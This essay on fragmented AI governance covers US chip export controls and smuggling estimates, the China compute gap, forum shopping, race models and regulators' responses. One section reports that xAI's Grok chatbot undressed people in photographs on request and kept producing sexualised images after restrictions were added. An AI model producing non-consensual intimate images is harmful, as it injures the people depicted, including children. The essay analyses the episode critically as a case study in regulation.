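| October 2023 | New threshold that ignores the links | Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule" with licences for most of the world | BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
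| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales to China stopped |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | China restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Beijing rationed imports, and few chips arrived before August |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries | Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence |

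Nvidia responded to the 2022 export controls as companies often respond to tax law, by redesigning its chips to fall just below the thresholds (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the thresholds, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new ones. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip from 2022.

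The diffusion rule was far more ambitious. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, sorted countries into tiers and would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Industry and US allies protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule. The control on weights never took effect, but in June 2026 the government used export powers against finished models.

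The decision to allow H200 sales followed a meeting between Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. In the official announcement, BIS justified the decision by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips.

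Reports differ on how many AI chips BIS has approved for sale to China. House committee records show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Bloomberg put the total at 272,000, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), and some of the buyers were on a Pentagon list of companies that assist the Chinese military.

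By either count, Beijing became the tighter bottleneck. In July 2026, deliveries were still negligible despite a growing number of licensed buyers, as Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. On paper that conflicts with the American rule, which offers case-by-case review only for chips that stay in China or Macau. (US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so the companies might satisfy both governments there.)

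Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The company gave no reason. At an assumed $30,000 each, the sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the approvals in the House records.

### The position in late 2026

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent one in a data centre abroad. Anyone who supplies chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. This threshold, explained in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), equals about 760 H200s,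 which is very few for training a frontier model. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. Sales to American companies there are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. It formally repeals the diffusion rule, 18 months after the government stopped defending it. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

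In December 2026, a Chinese developer cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips. It needs permission from two governments to import the H200, which Nvidia has stopped shipping. It may also lose much of the computing power it rents abroad.

### What reaches China anyway

Smugglers don't report how many AI chips they sell to China, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number in two ways. The first starts with the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) It discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators have found about a quarter of the trade, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume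 each handles, which gives a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI based its figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Other estimates are in the same range. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. The analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the Chinese side of its estimate, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three.

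Evidence from records is firmer but covers much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips in about six months. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Trade statistics hint at a much larger flow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, though this one is very large.

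The controls can still be working despite smuggling on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but only 3% of the world's. This implies that China had about 9% of the world's total, including smuggled chips. Chinese buyers were also paying up to twice the normal price on the black market, which suggests that they could not get enough chips legally.

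### What China can make

Huawei is the main alternative to Nvidia in China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia this year. Its Ascend 950 has roughly half the processing power of an Nvidia H100, and the company will make about 1.5 million chips, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million.

Memory is the main bottleneck for Chinese AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Chinese factories also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so the transistor density of their chips will probably stay at about half of TSMC's until 2030. These limits come from export controls on memory and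 chipmaking machines, including Dutch and Japanese controls. They look more durable than the limits on finished chips, which the US government has loosened and tightened almost every year.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat they could remove, and from that estimated the power available for computing. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to judge which chips would fill the buildings. Their estimate for the three buildings in operation is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Only two of the other Chinese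 sites they examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei campus.

| Measure, 2026 | China | United States | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip output, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 4% |
| Horinger and the largest US site, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | About 1.1 million | 7% |
| Data centre capacity of all kinds | 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% |

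The power figures in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) show that China has plenty of electricity and buildings. It is short of good chips to put in them. In September, Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

It is harder to say how much of this shortage the US controls caused. Huawei would trail Nvidia somewhat anyway, and since 2025 Beijing has turned away chips that the US government was willing to sell. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 879,000 chips in the House records, and most were about as powerful as the H200, the deliveries would have roughly equalled the computing power of Huawei's output for 2026. The Chinese government chose to give up much of that, presumably to protect its own chip industry. American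 policy caused that part of the shortage only if Beijing would have welcomed Nvidia had there been no controls to fear.

### Why Chinese models are still close

Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, although differences in computing power alone would put Chinese models years behind. In the British institute's tests of hacking skills, two earlier Chinese models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, is on a US trade blacklist and so faces stricter controls than most of its rivals.

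Chinese chips are also becoming good enough for more AI work. In December 2026 the developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported. DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Z.ai has reportedly built a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). Weaker chips can run a finished model more easily than they can train one, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips are starting to power training too. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

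Several factors may explain how China has produced good models with few chips. Chinese developers have had to become efficient, they have used smuggled and rented Nvidia chips as well as their own, and American companies accuse some of them of training on American models' answers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already argued that Chinese models would soon match American ones, and that the US advantage lay in total computing power, which determines how widely a country can use AI. The American lead may also be larger than public tests suggest, because the leading US companies have stronger unreleased models.

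RAND's distinction matters for safety. A chip shortage limits how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, how many experiments they can try and how many customers they can serve. It does much less to stop one of these companies from training a single dangerous model and publishing the weights, which is all the lone defector in the Leviathan argument needs to do. Anyone with enough hardware can then use the model, including people in countries with no chip controls.

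### Time for safety, or fuel for a race

Supporters of the controls argue that advanced AI depends on computing power, so denying China that power gives American developers a longer lead. They say this lead allows the developers to slow down when a model looks dangerous, because nobody is about to overtake them.

The evidence for the first link is mixed, as the Chinese models show, but it may strengthen. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train and that a frontier model could take millions by 2030, an increase that efficiency gains alone would struggle to offset. On the second link, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. So the controls probably preserve some lead.

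The last link is the weak one, because the controls leave American developers free to use the lead however they like. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 is the clearest case of a company giving up some of the lead for safety, and would use up between a fifth and a third of a four-to-seven-month lead. But under its policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if no competitor is close, and its closest competitors are American. US developers share the lead over China, and any of them can use it up by racing the others. The federal government could require them to use it for safety, but its accord with six companies is voluntary, and its representative at the UN cited strategic competition as a reason not to regulate.

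Critics argue that the controls make the race worse. The stated aim of the January 2026 rule is "to maintain the United States' technological superiority". If China expects to be kept behind permanently, it has little to gain from restraint and a strong reason to build its own supply chain quickly. In prisoners' dilemma terms, the controls are evidence to China that the United States cares about the lead itself, a situation in which Krasner found nothing to bargain over.

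Beijing's refusal of H200s it could have bought fits this account, because a government that cared only about having the most computing power next year would have taken them. But China was already pursuing independence in 2014, when it set up its state fund for the chip industry, eight years before the first AI chip controls. There is also no sign that Chinese developers would go slower if they had more chips, and they would more likely train larger models. American developers compete most fiercely with one another, and the controls do not affect that competition.

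The evidence that the controls have reduced China's computing power is much stronger than the evidence that they have sped up a race or that anyone has used the time gained for safety. Their value for safety therefore depends on a domestic policy that does not yet exist.

### The cost to cooperation

China has answered with export controls of its own, so each side can now hurt the other's industry. In 2023 it began to require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, a requirement that closely copied the foreign direct product rule. It suspended the requirement after Trump and Xi met.

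The United States and China opened their AI talks in September 2026 with the chip controls in force, so the controls have not made cooperation impossible. They may even help, because the United States could offer to relax them in exchange for concessions on safety. It has not done this so far. When it relaxed its H200 policy, it required protections for American buyers and checks on Chinese ones, but no commitment on how China develops AI.

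Export controls protect the American lead today, but they could make a verified agreement to limit the training of dangerous models harder to reach later, because smuggling hides computing power. Such an agreement would require the American and Chinese governments to know roughly where the large clusters are. If a third of China's computing power arrived through front companies, its owners have good reason to conceal it, and inspectors would have more trouble finding it than if Nvidia had sold the chips openly.

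### Can a unilateral control belong to a polycentric order?

In Vincent Ostrom's account of a polycentric order, centres of authority govern themselves, adjust to one another under shared rules and have somewhere to take their disputes. The arrangements among the chipmaking countries meet part of that description. The Netherlands and Japan wrote their own controls under their own laws, and the United States exempted both countries from a rule that would have duplicated those controls. The adjustment was unequal, because both governments knew that the United States could apply its law to their companies' factories if they refused to cooperate. But they kept some discretion over what to control and when.

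Export controls on AI chips do not fit the description of a polycentric order between the United States and China. The United States is trying to limit what China can do, and the two share no rule on chips that either accepts as fair. The controls could still support a wider order if their conditions were general, for example if any developer could buy chips after meeting a safety standard that outsiders could check. At present the conditions depend on where a company has its headquarters, so an American developer with no safety framework can buy as many Blackwell chips as it can afford, while a Chinese developer with an excellent framework can buy none.

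The five countries in the November 2026 rule are in a weaker position than either the allies or China. They make few of the chips or machines, so they have little to bargain with, and governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and further licence requirements. Those who object to the rule also have weaker recourse than the American cities in Ostrom's system, which could take their neighbours to court. A Malaysian data centre, for example, can send BIS a comment by 19 January 2027.

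## Mutual adjustment, forum shopping and races between the parts

The Netherlands and Japan aligned their chip export controls with American ones partly because the United States could have applied its own law to their companies. Elsewhere, governments have adjusted to one another without such pressure. But overlapping rules also let governments and companies choose those they prefer, and developers under different rules can push each other to be less cautious. Whether fragmented governance works as a polycentric order depends largely on whether mutual adjustment is stronger than these other two tendencies.

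### Links on paper

The OECD's definition of an AI system is probably the most widely shared text in AI law. In November 2023 the OECD revised it to a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. The same phrase appears in the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and California's SB 53.

| Kind of link | What it does | Where it is written |
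|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | Gives several laws the same idea of an AI system | OECD definition of 2023; Article 3 of the AI Act; Article 2 of the Council of Europe convention; SB 53 |
| Shared threshold | Applies the main duties above 10²⁶ calculations | Biden's 2023 order; SB 53 |
| Accepted paperwork | Lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports | SB 53 |
| Pledge turned into duty | Makes developers publish a safety framework and follow it | SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |
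| Borrowed findings | Makes signatories consider risks that the network of safety institutes identifies, if the AI Office endorses its work | Safety chapter of the EU code |
| Avoided duplication | Exempts the Netherlands and Japan from US rules on chipmaking equipment | US export rule of December 2024 |
| Joint work | Lets nine members of the network test AI agents together | Published results of the July 2025 exercise |

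Laws that make company frameworks binding matter much more than a shared definition, which saves lawyers some time but does not affect any model.

Copying can also spread mistakes. A very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations would fall below California's threshold, and would have fallen below Biden's. It would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so some disagreement between regulators has a benefit.

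None of these links involves China, and none provides a way to settle disputes between governments.

### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means choosing, leaving or creating venues to get rules or members that suit one's interests. Cihon and colleagues list four forms: moving an issue to another venue, abandoning an organisation, creating a new one, and working in several at once to make them compete. A government may do this to gain more influence, or to placate critics at home by sending their complaint to a body that can do nothing about it.

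The standard historical case is intellectual property. Developing countries tried to deal with patents and trade through the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where they had a majority. Richer countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and then, over developing countries' protests, to the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). The resulting 1994 agreement set minimum standards of protection for every WTO member. The change of venue mattered because the WTO could authorise trade sanctions against countries that broke the rules, and countries that wanted the benefits of membership had to accept the patent rules too.

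AI governance has a few cases of forum shopping. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD. The project began in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with the United States as a member. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have also looked for another venue, because the UN convention that hosts the talks works by consensus. Cihon and colleagues compare this with the campaign against landmines, which left the same convention and obtained a separate treaty. In 2025 the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, held its own consultations on autonomous weapons.

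The clearest recent examples of forum shopping involve new venues. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel and promoted its own partnership, Pax Silica, while China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Companies can forum-shop too. Meta refused to sign the EU's code and later wrote the first draft of the White House accord.

There is little evidence of what motivates these governments and companies. A government that joins a second forum may just want to belong to both, and Meta would probably have wanted a favorable American agreement even if Europe had never written a code. The evidence of motive is stronger in the American case, because US officials have openly said that they reject global governance of AI.

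The evidence for regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where or how to operate so that weaker rules apply, is strongest for chips. Nvidia redesigned its products to fall below the American thresholds, and Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape a safety law. This is only mildly reassuring, because the safety laws mostly require documents, and writing a document is much cheaper than moving a company.

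### Does fragmentation serve the powerful?

Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, see the patent case as part of a pattern. They argue that powerful states, above all the United States, keep international law fragmented because fragmentation lets them stay dominant at a time when open hierarchy looks illegitimate.

Their most interesting mechanism is that fragmentation makes it harder for weaker states to trade votes. These states are numerous and want different things, so they seldom agree on any single issue. Weak groups in a national legislature can support each other's causes, but that requires a venue that decides many issues at once. Suppose Malaysia would support strict safety rules in return for easier access to chips. No AI forum decides both matters, so nobody can offer Malaysia the trade.

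Fragmentation also makes a powerful state's threat to leave a venue more credible, because another is always available. And because fragmentation looks accidental, nobody has to answer for the result. Benvenisti and Downs accept that much of the early fragmentation after the Second World War was accidental, but they add that the great powers did nothing to carry out the UN Charter's plan to coordinate bodies such as the International Monetary Fund through the UN's Economic and Social Council.

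They describe four strategies that powerful states use to keep the system fragmented, and each has some parallel in AI:

- They prefer many narrow agreements to a broad one. Chips, safety tests and military AI all have separate talks.
- They negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings. The AI summits have a new host and a new agenda each time.
- They avoid independent officials and judges with real authority. The UN panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", and it has no dedicated budget.
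- They switch venues when the old one becomes too responsive to weaker states. Pax Silica took shape as the UN process grew.

The fit is good, but it doesn't prove intent. Britain, France and India each hosted one of the summits for their own reasons, and a series of meetings without a permanent staff could arise without anyone planning it.

Weaker actors also shop for forums. After losing the fight over the 1994 agreement, developing countries took the question of drug patents to health bodies, and in 2001 they won a WTO declaration that the agreement should not prevent governments from protecting public health. In AI, India made access to computing and skills central to a summit it hosted, and the UN majority created the scientific panel despite American opposition. Benvenisti and Downs expect such efforts to succeed occasionally. But Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has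 led most of the successful cases, and a government with a small budget cannot send experts to every meeting.

A central body would not necessarily be fairer. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank may simply have institutionalized state power, and that lobbyists would have only one institution to target. Still, Benvenisti and Downs's argument is more worrying for AI than for most subjects, because the states best able to leave a forum host the frontier developers. If they leave, the forum can keep nearly all its members but lose its power over the most dangerous models.

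### A race under partial rules

Partial coverage has a similar effect on companies. Suppose developers A and B each have a new model, and each can test it fully or release it at once. The numbers are the value of each outcome to each developer.

| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A releases at once | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

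This is another prisoners' dilemma. Releasing at once is always worth 1 more than testing, so without a law both release at once and each gets 2.

A law changes this if the expected penalty for an untested release is greater than 1. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to be worth more than 4. When the law covers both developers, both test and each gets 3. A company can therefore be sincere when it asks the government to regulate its whole industry.

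Now suppose the law covers only A, with an expected penalty of 1.5. A gets 1 if it tests and 0.5 if it releases, so it tests. B releases and gets 4. A got 2 when there was no law, so it has good reason to lobby for repeal, move abroad or demand that the law cover B. The clauses on rival releases in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks give the two companies a way out of the same position.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) gives a fuller model. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

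If nobody knows any team's capability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the cases the team would have won anyway, which are 1 in n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

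When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity, e, lowers these chances to 0% and 60%, so better relations between rivals greatly reduce the risk in this model.

Surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the model rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because teams skimp more on safety when they can see that the race is close. Most laws in the patchwork require disclosure, which could have the same effect if it revealed developers' capabilities. But a law can require developers to publish their safeguards without requiring them to reveal how close they are to the next breakthrough.

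Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose μ and e are both 1, capabilities are unknown, and a law forces one of two teams to take full precautions. The other team can then win often without skipping many precautions, so its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. If there are three teams and the law binds only one, the other two still race each other, and the chance falls only from 67% to about 50%.

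This is more hopeful than the two-developer example, in which B releases regardless of what A does, because a team in the model loses everything in a disaster and so cuts corners only as far as it needs to. A one-sided law therefore helps most if it leaves only one rival outside and that rival fears a disaster. AI developers disagree about how likely a disaster is, and several remain outside any given law.

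### The pull of a large market

A law that applies to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they are based, covers more rivals. The political scientist David Vogel called the result the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers that wanted Californian customers had to build cleaner cars, and then had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere. The Brussels effect is the EU's equivalent, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that it needs a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, and targets that cannot easily leave, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version of a product for each market.

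In the two-developer example, a European law also covers B if B sells in Europe. B could avoid the law by staying out of the European market, but that makes sense only if its European sales are worth less than the gain of 1 from releasing early. Some companies do stay out for a time. In 2024, Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

Bradford's last condition suggests that large markets with strict rules should influence training and testing more than filters on what a model produces. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so tests done for Europe cover every other market too. But it can switch a filter on or off according to the user's location. Grok, xAI's chatbot, provides an unusually good test of the prediction about filters.

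### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, many users of the social network X found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request and post the altered pictures publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Regulators in many countries had some power over X, and turning the feature off would not have been difficult, so this was an easy test of whether fragmented governance can respond to harm.

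Most of the early dates below come from Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors | Confirmed that they would investigate |
| 3 January | India | Sent X a formal notice |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator | Demanded an explanation by 9 January |
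| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents on Grok |
| 9 January | X | Limited Grok's image replies to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation |
| 14 January | X | Said Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing |
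| 16 January | The Philippines | Blocked Grok, until 21 January |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator | Opened its own investigation |

X changed course before any regulator had finished a case, so threats seem to have mattered more than findings. Two countries had already blocked Grok, and Ofcom (2026) had pointed out that it could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the site. There is no good way to separate the effects of these pressures from one another or from the effect of the bad publicity.

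Japan's experience also suggests that penalties matter. On 9 January, its government asked X for improvements under an AI law that has no penalties, and more than a week later X had not replied.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to cut off access, though neither is among the largest markets. Indonesia could act without a coalition or an international agreement, which is an advantage of having many independent centres. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X announced new safeguards, and Indonesia lifted its own on 1 February.

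The restrictions were partial. xAI said it was blocking such images in "jurisdictions where it's illegal" but did not name them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). Bradford's condition would lead us to expect this of a filter. Ofcom did not ask for wider restrictions, since British law does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. Even where the restrictions applied, they did not always work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

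Overlapping authorities covered some of each other's gaps. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images made by the separate Grok app, because Britain's Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. The data protection regulator could examine the app because it was investigating whether xAI had used personal data lawfully to develop and run Grok.

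The EU had a clearer division of labour. Ireland's media regulator worked through the Commission, which takes over a case from national regulators once it opens formal proceedings, as PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes. There is much less evidence of coordination between countries. Regulators mentioned each other's cases but mostly sent X separate demands.

The formal cases have been slow. In October Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of its investigation into X for the time being, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, and it had still not decided whether there were grounds for a provisional finding on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The Commission's case had no outcome by early December either. Its previous case against X took almost two years to produce a fine of €120 million (Bellissens, *European Commission fines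 X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Vergnolle's research shows a weakness in the European law that the Commission is enforcing. The law requires large platforms to assess their own risks, and a company that decides which of its services to assess can leave out a dangerous one. X had published three annual reports without mentioning Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".

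European lawmakers responded by adding a ban, known as the "Grok amendment", to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The ban became binding eleven months after the scandal, which is fast for the EU, but enforcement has been less impressive so far. Before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to the Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The day after it began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available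 in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

*The Grok Nudify Controversy*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents the affair as an example of why AI needs international regulation. A common rule would have made it harder for xAI to turn on its safeguards country by country. But Britain and the EU already had laws against much of the material Grok produced, and their regulators spent most of a year deciding whether X had broken them. An international rule would have left that work to the same regulators unless it also created a body to enforce it.

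## Whether the patchwork depends on state power

X restricted Grok before any regulator had finished a case against it, probably because several governments could fine or block it. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the credible prospect that a state will legislate or punish if voluntary arrangements fail. If companies restrain themselves only because a state might otherwise step in, even the voluntary parts of AI governance depend on state power.

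### Accepting limits to avoid worse ones

Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, treat a legislative threat as a matter of probability. A company's response depends on how likely legislators are to carry out the threat, and how. In simplified form, a voluntary limit is worth accepting if

cost of the limit < (p₀ − p₁) × cost of the law

where p₀ is the chance of a law if the company does nothing and p₁ is the chance if it restrains itself. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million, and self-restraint would cut the chance of it from 50% to 20%. The company should accept a limit that costs up to $30 million. If the chance is only 10% to begin with and self-restraint halves it, the most it should accept is $5 million.

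Voluntary effort should therefore rise and fall with the threat of law, except when a company thinks a law is certain. The company then has no reason to try to prevent the law through voluntary effort, though it may still want a head start on compliance.

Eckert and Héritier provide some evidence from European industry in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. They found that the threat of legislation prompted plastics and paper makers to regulate themselves. Plastics makers feared a new law, and paper makers feared a stricter one. The threat was less credible because the European Commission's environment department wanted legislation while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation. Once the industries had headed off the laws, the threat faded, and officials did little to check that companies kept their promises. The plastics scheme worked poorly, and the paper scheme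 did better only because the market rewarded it.

### What can replace the threat

Börzel (2010) argues in *Governance with/out Government* that the weaker a state is, the more it needs companies and charities to provide public goods, but the less reason they have to provide them. World politics has a similar problem because it has no central enforcer.

Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, answer that other pressures can do the work of a strong state. Börzel's own paper names four, and each has a rough parallel in AI:

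- **Fear that nobody else will act.** Multinationals in South Africa paid for HIV programmes because they needed healthy workers. Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software, as Chatham House recounts.
- **A foreign state.** A multinational's home government can hold it to standards abroad. In AI the direction is often reversed, with the EU regulating American developers that sell there.
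- **Customers.** Campaigners can damage a brand, which matters most to companies with cautious buyers.
- **Peers.** South African mining companies press one another to behave because one company's misconduct can lower the whole industry's share prices. AI developers have some reason to do the same after a rival's accident.

These pressures are real but limited. The HIV programmes at first covered only employees and their families, and early access to Mythos Preview likewise went only to chosen partners. A brand campaign puts little pressure on a developer that works for an army or gives its model away. Foreign regulation does not really replace state power either because, as Börzel notes, it still requires a strong state somewhere.

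### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources is a more serious challenge to the idea that cooperation needs a threat from above. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight features of communities that had managed pastures, forests or irrigation for generations:

1. Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
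3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the users and the resource, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Sanctions start small and grow with repeated or serious violations.
6. Users have cheap, quick ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small organisations operate within bigger ones.

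In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, families could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could count the cows, and one extra cow did little lasting harm, so a fine was enough. Ostrom's seventh principle differs sharply from the shadow of hierarchy, because her communities needed a government that left their rules alone, but not necessarily one that threatened them.

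Frontier AI has few enough actors for this kind of self-government. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, and six signed the White House accord. But the group's boundary is much less clear, because anyone with enough hardware can alter an open-weight model.

Monitoring is harder than in Törbel because rivals can see a release but not a training run or internal deployment. Anthropic overlooked a gap in its own classifiers for eleven months, so its competitors had little chance of noticing it.

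The same AI companies interact repeatedly, releasing models every few months and hiring from one another, which gives them chances to reward restraint and punish cheating. But a developer that expects to pull permanently ahead has little reason to care how its rivals will treat it next year.

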